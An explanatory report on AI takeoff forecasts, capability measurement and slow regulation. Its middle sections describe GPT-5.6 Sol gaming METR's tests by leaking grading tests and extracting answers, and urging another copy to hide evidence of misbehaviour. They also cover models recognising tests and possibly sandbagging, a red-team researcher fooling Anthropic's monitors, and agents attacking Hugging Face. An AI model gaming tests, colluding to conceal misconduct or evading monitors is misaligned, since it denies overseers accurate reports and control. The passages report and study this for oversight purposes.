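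Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo without offering predictions that could separate their views. They eventually found one, and in early 2022 they recorded a bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

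Yudkowsky gave the outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano did, so it should shift the odds towards Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two. This evidence is modest, and part of it concerns speed rather than continuity, because steady progress could also have reached gold by 2025 if it was fast enough. The Epoch Capabilities Index supports Christiano's view, since it shows steep growth but no general leap.

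The slow spread of AI doesn't help us choose between them. Yudkowsky has long expected regulation and other obstacles to keep AI from transforming the economy before it becomes extremely dangerous. So he and Narayanan both predict disappointing adoption figures, though they disagree completely about what happens afterwards. The figures fit less well with Christiano's view that AI would speed up the world economy before it became extremely powerful.

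### From automated research to superintelligence

Change could be abrupt even without a hidden threshold if automated research is fast enough. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he warned that six months of fully automated research might produce more algorithmic progress than the whole period since the Transformer (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. Nine years of progress in six months would be an 18-fold acceleration.

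Fitting the same nine years of progress into four weeks would take a speed-up of nearly 120-fold. In Davidson's example of a computing bottleneck, the speed-up can't exceed about 30-fold, so the nine years of progress would take almost four months. For the last stage to take only weeks, either the bottleneck would have to be weak or the remaining progress would have to be much less than nine years' worth.

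Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it could take a year or less to get from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence that nobody can control. A year would count as moderate by duration, but it would leave little time to use the early systems to make the later ones safe.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives reasons why the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence might be wider. AI learns largely from human work, so matching people may be easier than surpassing them. Its abilities are also uneven. A model can beat experts at one task and then forget what it was doing, while genius may require many skills and no serious weakness. These are good reasons to doubt that AI would cross the gap in days, but AI systems could also learn from results they check themselves.

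Christiano claimed that AI advanced mathematics more in October 2026 than mathematicians had in the previous decade, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). He asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He acknowledged that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but it also attracts much more money and attention.

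The comparison is suggestive, but testing an idea for training AI may take thousands of chips, while a mathematician can check a proof without running a large experiment. The surge also partly reflects when companies published. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from one model on 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), making months of work public in a single day. The company warned that results without a machine-checked proof could contain errors.

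### Where AI 2027 belongs

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is probably the best-known story of a fast takeoff. In it, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027, makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by the autumn, and reaches superintelligence around the end of the year.

The final stage takes nine months to a year, which Bostrom would call moderate, although many readers remember it as an explosion. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call it fast. It includes a race between the United States and China, which Kilian and colleagues would associate with a competitive takeoff. It would probably fail Christiano's economic test, because the world economy has barely changed when superintelligence arrives. Effects on the physical world take longer. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez, another host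 of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that once AGI exists in data centres, robots and infrastructure become the main bottleneck.

The year in the title was not the team's median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that nearly everyone on the team considered 2027 one of the most likely single years, or close to it. At least one member's median had moved later by the time they published. When the possible dates stretch far into the future, the most likely year can come well before the median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened.

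Lifland adds that a scenario writer can't just choose the most probable event at each step. If something dramatic has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who did that would never include it, even though it has a 52% chance of happening within two years. *AI 2027* is therefore best read as one detailed path among many, and a missed date is only weak evidence against a takeoff of that speed.

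Events have roughly kept up with the scenario so far. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Anthropic's doubled pace is several months ahead of it. The comparison is loose because METR measured overall gains in ability, while the scenario counts only progress in algorithms.

### Christiano's warning of November 2026

In November 2026 several news outlets accurately reported that Christiano saw a high risk of AI taking control within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) gives the text of his first Hinton Lecture, delivered in Toronto on 9 November, which opens with that claim. He also says that no quantitative model supports any particular probability. His comparison to a coin flip applies only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can, and he expects them to be more careful.

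The lecture is mainly about risk. Christiano gave a clearer forecast of speed a week later in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. According to the interview's title, AI that can overthrow the government is possibly 12 months away. That is a fair summary of a possibility, but his estimate implies about a two-in-three chance that superintelligence takes longer.

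He was even less certain in September, when he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years (Christiano, 2026). OpenAI had predicted that its systems might be capable of it within 18 months.

His estimates have risen quickly. Infobae reports that in September he gave a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. By mid-November he told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He also raised his chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, based on data he has little confidence in.

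thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes his reasons. One was AI's performance on research in computer science and mathematics, and the other was the evidence about Anthropic's pace from the company and METR. His warning is therefore partly a response to METR's assessment and can't serve as independent confirmation of it.

Christiano says his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress. He doesn't say the trend has broken, so his new forecast is compatible with his old belief in continuity.

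### Forecasts of arrival and of speed

The table keeps the date of human-level AI apart from the speed of progress afterwards. The dates are medians, except in the last row.

| Forecast | Arrival | Speed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (2026) | AGI by 2050, if it arrives before 2100 | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (2026) | AGI by 2047, on the same condition | |
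| AI Impacts surveys of researchers (2022 and 2023) | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task by 2047 | 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years, 60% within thirty |
| Kokotajlo | AGI by 2029 | About a year in *AI 2027* |
| Cotra | | Perhaps a year or less after AI research is automated |
| Christiano | One-in-three chance of superintelligence by November 2027 without a slowdown | |

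The Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Half of that probability falls by 2050, so these experts in effect put only about a 40% chance on AGI by then. They have also tended to underestimate AI progress, as in their forecasts for programming and software tasks.

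*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) describes a 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. The median date they gave for full automation of every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. But when they were asked about every occupation instead, the median date was 2116. A gap of almost seventy years between two such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

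In the 2022 survey, the typical respondent thought vastly superhuman AI was more likely than not to arrive within thirty years of machines being able to outperform people at every task, but unlikely to arrive within two. Davidson gave a 50% chance to a takeoff of under three years. The two forecasts cover different intervals, so the comparison is rough, but takeoff specialists seem to expect a faster takeoff than AI researchers in general.

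Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that he also saw an 80% to 90% chance of AGI within ten years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, treats a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible before 2030. Christiano sees no evidence of a slowdown within four years, according to BetaKit, though he accepts that the present pace can't last forever.

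### Evidence that would favour each view

The best evidence for slow change would come from AI companies, because they adopt AI faster than anyone else. If their agents handle most research tasks by the end of 2027 and their models still improve no faster than in 2026, the bottlenecks Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise probably apply to research too. Flat profits at ordinary firms would confirm Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy, but Yudkowsky also expects flat profits there.

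An abrupt change would become much more likely if one model moved several years ahead of the trend in most abilities at once, especially without a matching increase in computing power. A lead that competitors couldn't close within a few months would also be evidence of an abrupt change. The absence of such a leap is weak evidence against Yudkowsky, since his argument allows for smooth progress up to a threshold. But each new model that arrives without a leap rules out a place where the threshold might have been.

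Christiano's version of continuity gives the clearest prediction, because he expects weaker forms of automated research to come first. AI would take over a quarter of the work, then half, then most of it, and each step would noticeably speed up research. Anthropic's recent acceleration looks like an early step of this kind. If AI research became fully automated without any further acceleration beforehand, and its pace then rose tenfold within weeks, he would have been wrong about continuity as well as speed.

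## Why is it hard to see how capable AI systems have become?

AI capabilities are hard to judge because the best models become too capable for the available tests to measure, and companies use them privately before outsiders can examine them. Models can also recognise when someone is testing them. Even with good measurements, most people misjudge steep growth.

### Tests that run out of hard questions

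A test can measure how capable a model is only if the model gets some of the questions wrong. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise further and the exam can't show which of two good models is better.

METR's time horizon fails in a different way, because METR can't put an upper limit on the estimate for a model that can do nearly all of the long tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks were that long. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then about 14 and a half hours, to eight or 20 hours. Statistical choices also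 matter more near the ceiling. In March METR (2026) described a correction to its statistical model that cut the horizons of recent systems by up to 20% but had less effect on older ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI gave METR to test in June 2026, added the problem of cheating. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

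| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

The middle interval is so wide because discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds when you are barefoot and over 3,000 in boots.

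METR rejected all three figures. Based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI abilities, it concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. This was sensible, but an estimate that relies on the trend is a poor way to tell whether the trend has broken.

Tests can also be faulty from the start. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was long the standard test of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% had flawed checks that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and said the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

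The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved everything correctly might score only about 84%. A higher score could partly reflect luck or memorized answers. The forecasters in Epoch AI's survey had expected 88% by the end of 2025, which may have been more than a model could achieve by solving the problems correctly.

### The cost of a month-long test

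METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. METR averages several successful attempts, so it would need to time more than one person per task. If it wanted three successes per task and half of all attempts failed, each task would cost $48,000 and thirty tasks would cost over $1.4 million. The human timings for METR's original time-horizon paper cost over $150,000, according to a comment by one of the paper's researchers on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*.

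AI companies could easily afford such sums, but money can't make the work go faster. Timing a person on a month-long task takes at least a month, and Lee points out that many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to attempt one. If METR takes four months to build a set of tasks twice as long as the best model can handle, and the time horizon doubles every four months, models will have caught up by the time the tasks are ready.

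METR has therefore relied heavily on estimates. It reported that, as of January, it had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The *Notes* show how unreliable the other figures can be. Their author had designed a task that nobody completed in METR's timed trials, so METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a tester the author had recruited. Both earned more if the tester reported more hours. The author says they were honest, but METR's data still list more time for the easy version of the task (18 hours) than for the hard one (10 hours).

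Recalculating METR's 2025 results without the tasks whose length METR had estimated hardly changed the trend. One possible reason is that models then failed nearly all of the hardest tasks, so it made little difference whether METR had put a task at 10 hours or 18. Newer models do complete tasks of this length, so errors in the estimates matter more.

Long tasks are also hard to grade. *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a forum essay, notes that a month of software work probably involves talking to the people who want the software or writing code that others can maintain, and a program can't easily grade either of these. MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, avoids this problem by having models recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), AI agents can complete versions of this task that would take people weeks.

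By November, METR had enough long tasks to raise the limit on the task length it could measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length, called the time horizon, doubles every 3.6 months. But the longer tasks mainly help measure performance on work that is easy to check. When METR asked models to score philosophical arguments, the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. A reader who follows only the time horizon will therefore see rapid progress and miss the tasks on which models remain weak.

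### Models that outsiders can't test

AI companies often use their strongest models internally before anyone outside can try them. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that outsiders and policymakers struggle to judge the pace of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies.

Anthropic's recent acceleration is hard to see from its public models alone. thezvi writes that someone looking only at those models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one step up at Claude Mythos. That argument is much harder to defend given the unreleased models.

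*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why models used internally can be more powerful than the public versions. Companies sometimes remove the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and they may let the model change the company's code or start training runs. Internal models don't attract the user complaints or the scrutiny from competitors and researchers that released products do, so regulators learn about them mainly from the company.

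Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules:

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What regulators learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, though key boundaries remain untested | A general description of safety processes, and reports of serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, but a key term, "extensively", has no definition | Quarterly summaries of risk assessments, and incident reports within 15 days |
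| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a 2025 bill) | Partly, but its ban on non-compliant systems applies only to release outside the company | Code, training data and model weights, if regulators ask for them |

Regulators, in the last row, could demand almost everything, but they would first have to know that a company had a model worth asking about. New York makes developers register, which identifies the companies but not the models they use internally.

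The state laws require summaries instead of the underlying test results, so regulators cannot independently check the summaries. Companies also decide which changes to a model are big enough to report. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes every day through further training and new tools. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change seemed worth disclosing. Even quarterly reports filed on time can miss large gains, because a time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by almost 80% between reports.

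Other industries face stricter rules. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator has inspectors at power plants with live access to monitoring data, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before they start testing.

### What companies could report instead

Alan Chan and colleagues found that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. Earlier in the year, Chan and another team had proposed 14 indicators in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026).

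Companies could calculate some measures of how far AI is replacing researchers from their existing accounts. If it is, research spending on computing should rise relative to salaries, and more of the computing power should go to running AI systems that do research. Because these figures are commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that companies could report them confidentially and governments could work with industry-wide totals.

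Other indicators show whether people still understand and control the research. A company could test its monitoring by telling an AI system to sabotage a project in a realistic copy of the company's research environment, then recording how often the sabotage is caught. It could also track how the number of defects found in AI-written code varies with how carefully people checked it.

No indicator is enough by itself. A company might have fewer researchers because AI has automated their work, or because it is short of money. But people should worry if a company lets AI make more of its important decisions while defects in AI-written work increase.

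*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises the proposal for not saying what level of automation would be excessive, and points out that defect counts reveal problems only after they have happened. Both criticisms are fair, but comparable figures from every company would still be a big improvement on today's scattered disclosures. In May, for example, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

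Outsiders can sometimes get better access. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than testing each model at release. But companies grant this access voluntarily and keep some control over what the public learns, as with Anthropic's redactions in November. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says its conclusions did not change as a result, but it warns against treating the arrangement as formal oversight.

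### Models that recognise a test

AI developers increasingly report that their models remark on being tested, or behave differently when they seem to recognise a test. As a result, a model can look safer in testing than it is in ordinary use. It could also look less capable than it is, if it deliberately did badly.

A model can recognise a test without trying to deceive anyone, since a self-contained puzzle with an automatic score looks like a test to people too. But testers then can't easily tell how the model would have behaved if it hadn't recognised the test.

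METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI told METR of incidents that included attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. But METR found the overt cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. A successor that seemed much better behaved could worry METR more, because it might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave better, and METR says that tests before release can't rule this out.

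### Written reasoning becomes a weaker guide

Testers can learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, which sometimes shows a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. Reading the reasoning works best if the model has to write it out to solve hard problems, and if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent.

In early 2026 these conditions largely held. METR found that the most advanced models at the four companies relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and the companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Monitoring can depend heavily on access to this reasoning. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors could also have read the researcher's notes, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

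The first condition now looks weaker. According to the estimate described earlier, GPT-6 Astra can probably do tasks of 15 to 40 minutes without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI says it has evidence that "looped transformers", which run information through the same layers repeatedly, did not make its models much harder to monitor. 80,000 Hours wants Congress to ask for all the experiments behind that claim. Chan and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, write that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee. Written reasoning is still useful, but a harmless-looking record is weaker evidence than it was a year ago.

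### People underestimate exponential growth

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, asked people to continue rapidly growing series by intuition. One series, presented as a pollution index, went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index should reach roughly 22,000 after another five years. In experiments of this kind, it was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct answer. They made the same mistake with graphs, and their errors grew as the series became steeper. Neither an explanation of exponential growth nor everyday experience with growing quantities improved their answers.

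This mistake had practical consequences during the COVID-19 pandemic. If cases grow by 26% a day, they double every three days and multiply about a thousandfold in a month. If growth slows to 9% a day, they multiply only about thirteenfold. *How to Better Communicate the Exponential Growth of Infectious Diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) found that most participants drastically underestimated how many cases such a slowdown would prevent. They did better when given the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate. When asked how much time the slowdown would gain, the median participant answered correctly.

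Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) ran three studies in the United States in late March 2020. Participants tended to see the growth in coronavirus cases as a straight line. Those told to avoid this mistake gave higher estimates of the virus's growth and supported social distancing more strongly. So a warning can help, at least when the subject is concrete and urgent, even though explanations had failed in 1975.

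The same mistake would badly distort a forecast of AI progress. Suppose the time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. It reaches eight hours after one year and 512 hours after three. Someone who sees the seven-hour gain in the first year and expects the same gain every year will predict 22 hours after three years.

An AI forecast that is too low doesn't prove that the forecaster misunderstood exponential growth, because reasoned doubt about the trend can lead to the same number. The experts who expected AI to take until 2030 to handle eight-hour tasks may have understood the curve and expected it to flatten, as epidemics eventually do. Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants, by contrast, had no reason to think about limits.

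### Does the public lack alarm or information?

Polls suggest that Americans are worried about the pace of AI progress, even if they underestimate it. 80,000 Hours cites figures from November 2026 in which 67% of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly and only 2% say too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, including almost 80% of Republicans.

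These answers are compatible with the bias, because a person can think AI is moving too fast and still underestimate its speed. The polls don't show how fast respondents think AI is moving, or whether they are worried about superintelligence, their jobs or their children's homework. The concern also has limits, since 80,000 Hours estimates that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important reason for the backlash among voters in the November congressional elections.

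Still, a general lack of alarm is hard to reconcile with a majority of 67 to 2. It is clearer that people lack information they can use. The best-known measurement, METR's time horizon, is easy to misread. A time horizon of eight hours doesn't mean that an AI can work alone for eight hours or replace someone for a day. METR compares its tasks to work given to a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and most jobs are much messier. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every task. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

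Dramatic events are easier to understand. According to 80,000 Hours, the attack on Hugging Face and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone, did more than anything else to build support for action in Congress. Such events can make people demand a response, but a legislator can't learn from them whether there are two years left to prepare or ten.

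## Why do governments respond more slowly than AI changes?

Governments respond slowly because passing a law and starting to enforce it usually takes years, while some AI abilities double within months. Procedure causes part of the delay, but politicians also choose to wait, and they can move much faster when they want to. In June 2026, for example, a letter from the US government led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models the same evening.

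### Four stages of a public response

Before a law can change what AI companies do, officials have to notice a problem, politicians have to agree that it calls for a law, a legislature has to pass one, and an agency has to enforce it.

Governments that rely on annual reports can take up to a year to notice a change in AI. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments set up after a 2023 summit to inform their decisions, first appeared in January 2025. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could not keep up, so they began publishing updates between reports.

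For the other stages, the table uses dates for the European Union's AI Act from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. These durations are only a rough guide because they come from one law, which may not be typical.

| Stage | Rough duration | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Up to a year | From one edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to the next |
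| Agreeing on the need for a law | Half a year or more | From EU leaders' request for a definition of high-risk AI (October 2020) to the Commission's proposal (April 2021) |
| Legislating | About three years | From the proposal to the law's entry into force (August 2024) |
| Enforcing | Two to four years | From entry into force to the start of enforcement for general-purpose models (August 2026) and the last high-risk duties (August 2028) |

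Together the stages take six years or more. Even if a government finished all four in three years, an ability that doubled every seven months, as METR's time horizon did between 2019 and 2025, would grow about 35-fold in that time. At the more recent pace of one doubling every four months, it would grow 512-fold. If AI could do one-hour tasks when officials first noticed the problem, then by the time enforcement began it could do tasks of about a working week at the slower pace, or about three months at the faster one.

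| Length of the process | Growth if abilities double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 18 months | 6-fold | 23-fold |
| 3 years | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 5 years 3 months (AI Act, from proposal to enforcement for general-purpose models) | 512-fold | 55,000-fold |

A government that cut its three-year process to 18 months would more than make up for the faster pace of AI, since 23-fold growth over 18 months at the faster pace is less than 35-fold growth over three years at the earlier pace.

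Between the deal on the AI Act in December 2023 and the start of its enforcement in August 2026, METR's time horizon rose from about 4 minutes, for GPT-4, to at least 16 hours, a 240-fold increase.

Some laws remain useful despite growth on this scale. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense for a model that can complete 16-hour tasks as for one that can complete only 4-minute tasks. Rules that list particular abilities, or exempt activities that used to be harmless, go out of date much sooner.

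### Acting too early and acting too late

Technology tends to change faster than law, which legal scholars call the "pacing problem". AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) quotes Bengio, who describes a similar gap between the pace of AI and "our ability to implement effective safeguards".

Governments also have to know what to legislate about, so passing laws faster would not fully solve the problem. David Collingridge described this difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a government can easily change how it develops, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a government could easily have restricted cars when they were rare, but by the time smog and congestion were obvious,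 people had built cities around them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty with AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that a sudden leap in abilities could make it impossible to reduce the harm afterwards.

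In Collingridge's dilemma, waiting at least brings better knowledge. With AI, some of that knowledge may be out of date when it arrives, because a careful study of a model often appears after its successor is in use.

Some people conclude that governments should hold back. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, oppose policies based on speculative estimates of future risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a very high standard of proof can prevent governments from ever gathering the evidence they need to meet it. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish what embarrasses them. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what went wrong. Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel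 industries called for more research to delay regulation.

They therefore want the first AI rules to produce evidence, by making companies document and test their systems and disclose information about them. Such rules do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, so they partly avoid the dilemma. California moved in this direction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, arguing that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discussed the evidence dilemma, and the state then passed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure. But disclosure helps only if someone can act on the information, and that may require another law.

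### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, with uses such as facial recognition in mind. The final law also covers general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the law |
| December 2022 | The member states agree on their position, six days after ChatGPT comes out |
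| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal after three days of talks |
| August 2024 | The law enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties begins |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply (originally August 2026) |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside other products apply (originally August 2027) |

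Some of this delay was procedural. The law took almost eight months to enter into force after the December 2023 deal, although the main disputes were over. The grace periods that followed were deliberate, meant to give companies and regulators time to prepare. Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU* reported that the Commission could not penalise AI developers before August 2026, and that models already on the market had until 2027 to comply. So for a year the EU could not fine companies that broke its rules for new general-purpose models.

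Both kinds of cause contributed to the postponement of the high-risk duties, which apply to AI in areas where mistakes can seriously harm people, such as hiring or medical devices. Companies needed technical standards to know how to comply, and Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that they worried about the lack of standards and guidelines as the original deadline approached.

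But the postponement was also part of a political campaign to reduce regulation. In November 2024, three months after the AI Act entered into force, EU leaders called for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten packages of changes on subjects from agriculture to defence. The Council's announcement, in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presents the AI package as a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Some delay was hard to avoid because of the missing standards, but the campaign helps to explain why it met so little resistance. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, 423 members voted for the package and 57 against, with 174 abstentions.

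The EU took 39 months to pass the AI Act but only eight to amend it, from November 2025 to July 2026. The amendment moved deadlines, which is easier than writing a new law, but it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, after a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok. That ban applies from December 2026. EU procedure therefore allows new AI rules to pass within months if enough politicians want them.

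The rules for general-purpose models, which matter most for a takeoff, kept their original dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the amendment expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. But the office has modest resources. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post summarising New York Times reporting. The EU also did not appoint its 60-member scientific panel on advanced models until June 2026, although the Commission's timetable called for one by August 2025.

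Parekh writes that the law also largely exempts research and testing before release, so it was unclear whether it covered OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face during a test. Exempting research was reasonable when unreleased models could do little harm. Closing the gap may now require another amendment.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on the safety of advanced AI, and states have filled part of the gap. California and New York have disclosure laws, and an Illinois law will soon require leading developers to hire independent auditors, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). California will soon begin to approve and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

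In December 2025, President Trump signed an order intended to limit state regulation of AI (Hendrix, 2025, *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*). He has also called AI safety risks a "hoax" and says regulation would help China. The accord he signed with technology executives in September 2026 is voluntary.

Congress has been slow to act on AI even when its members noticed the risks quickly. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was too dangerous to release, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill to require safety testing. Parekh reports that five months later this bill and dozens of others had stalled. After the attack on Hugging Face, Representative Ted Lieu proposed requiring a "kill switch" but couldn't find enough support.

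The elections of November 2026 made AI legislation more likely. According to 80,000 Hours, a group that favours strong regulation, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a bill with every Democrat's support would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. 80,000 Hours thinks narrower measures, such as protecting models from theft, could win that much support. Congress could also attach AI rules to the annual defence bill, which presidents rarely want to veto.

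Even supporters of regulation disagree about what a law should contain and whether a federal law should override state laws, the Associated Press reported in December. If the new Congress, which meets in January 2027, legislated as quickly as the EU amended the AI Act, it would have a law by September 2027. At the speed of the original Act, it would take until 2030.

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States also starts from a weak position, because it never passed the general technology laws that AI rules could build on. They call this "regulatory debt". The Privacy Act of 1974, for example, covered only federal agencies. Congress then passed narrow privacy laws, often after a scandal. It protected video rental records in 1988, after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. An AI law passed in response to an incident might likewise cover that kind of incident and little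 else.

### The export controls of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary government review of advanced models before release. Ten days later, his administration used a much stronger power. Amazon researchers had found a way around some safeguards of Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most advanced model, and the government feared that people could use it for cyberattacks.

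Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received a letter on 12 June ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern, and that other public models could find the same software flaws.

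The government could act so quickly because it already had the legal power and didn't need a new law or agency. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department can notify individual companies of export risks through "is informed" letters, as it had done with the chip maker Nvidia.

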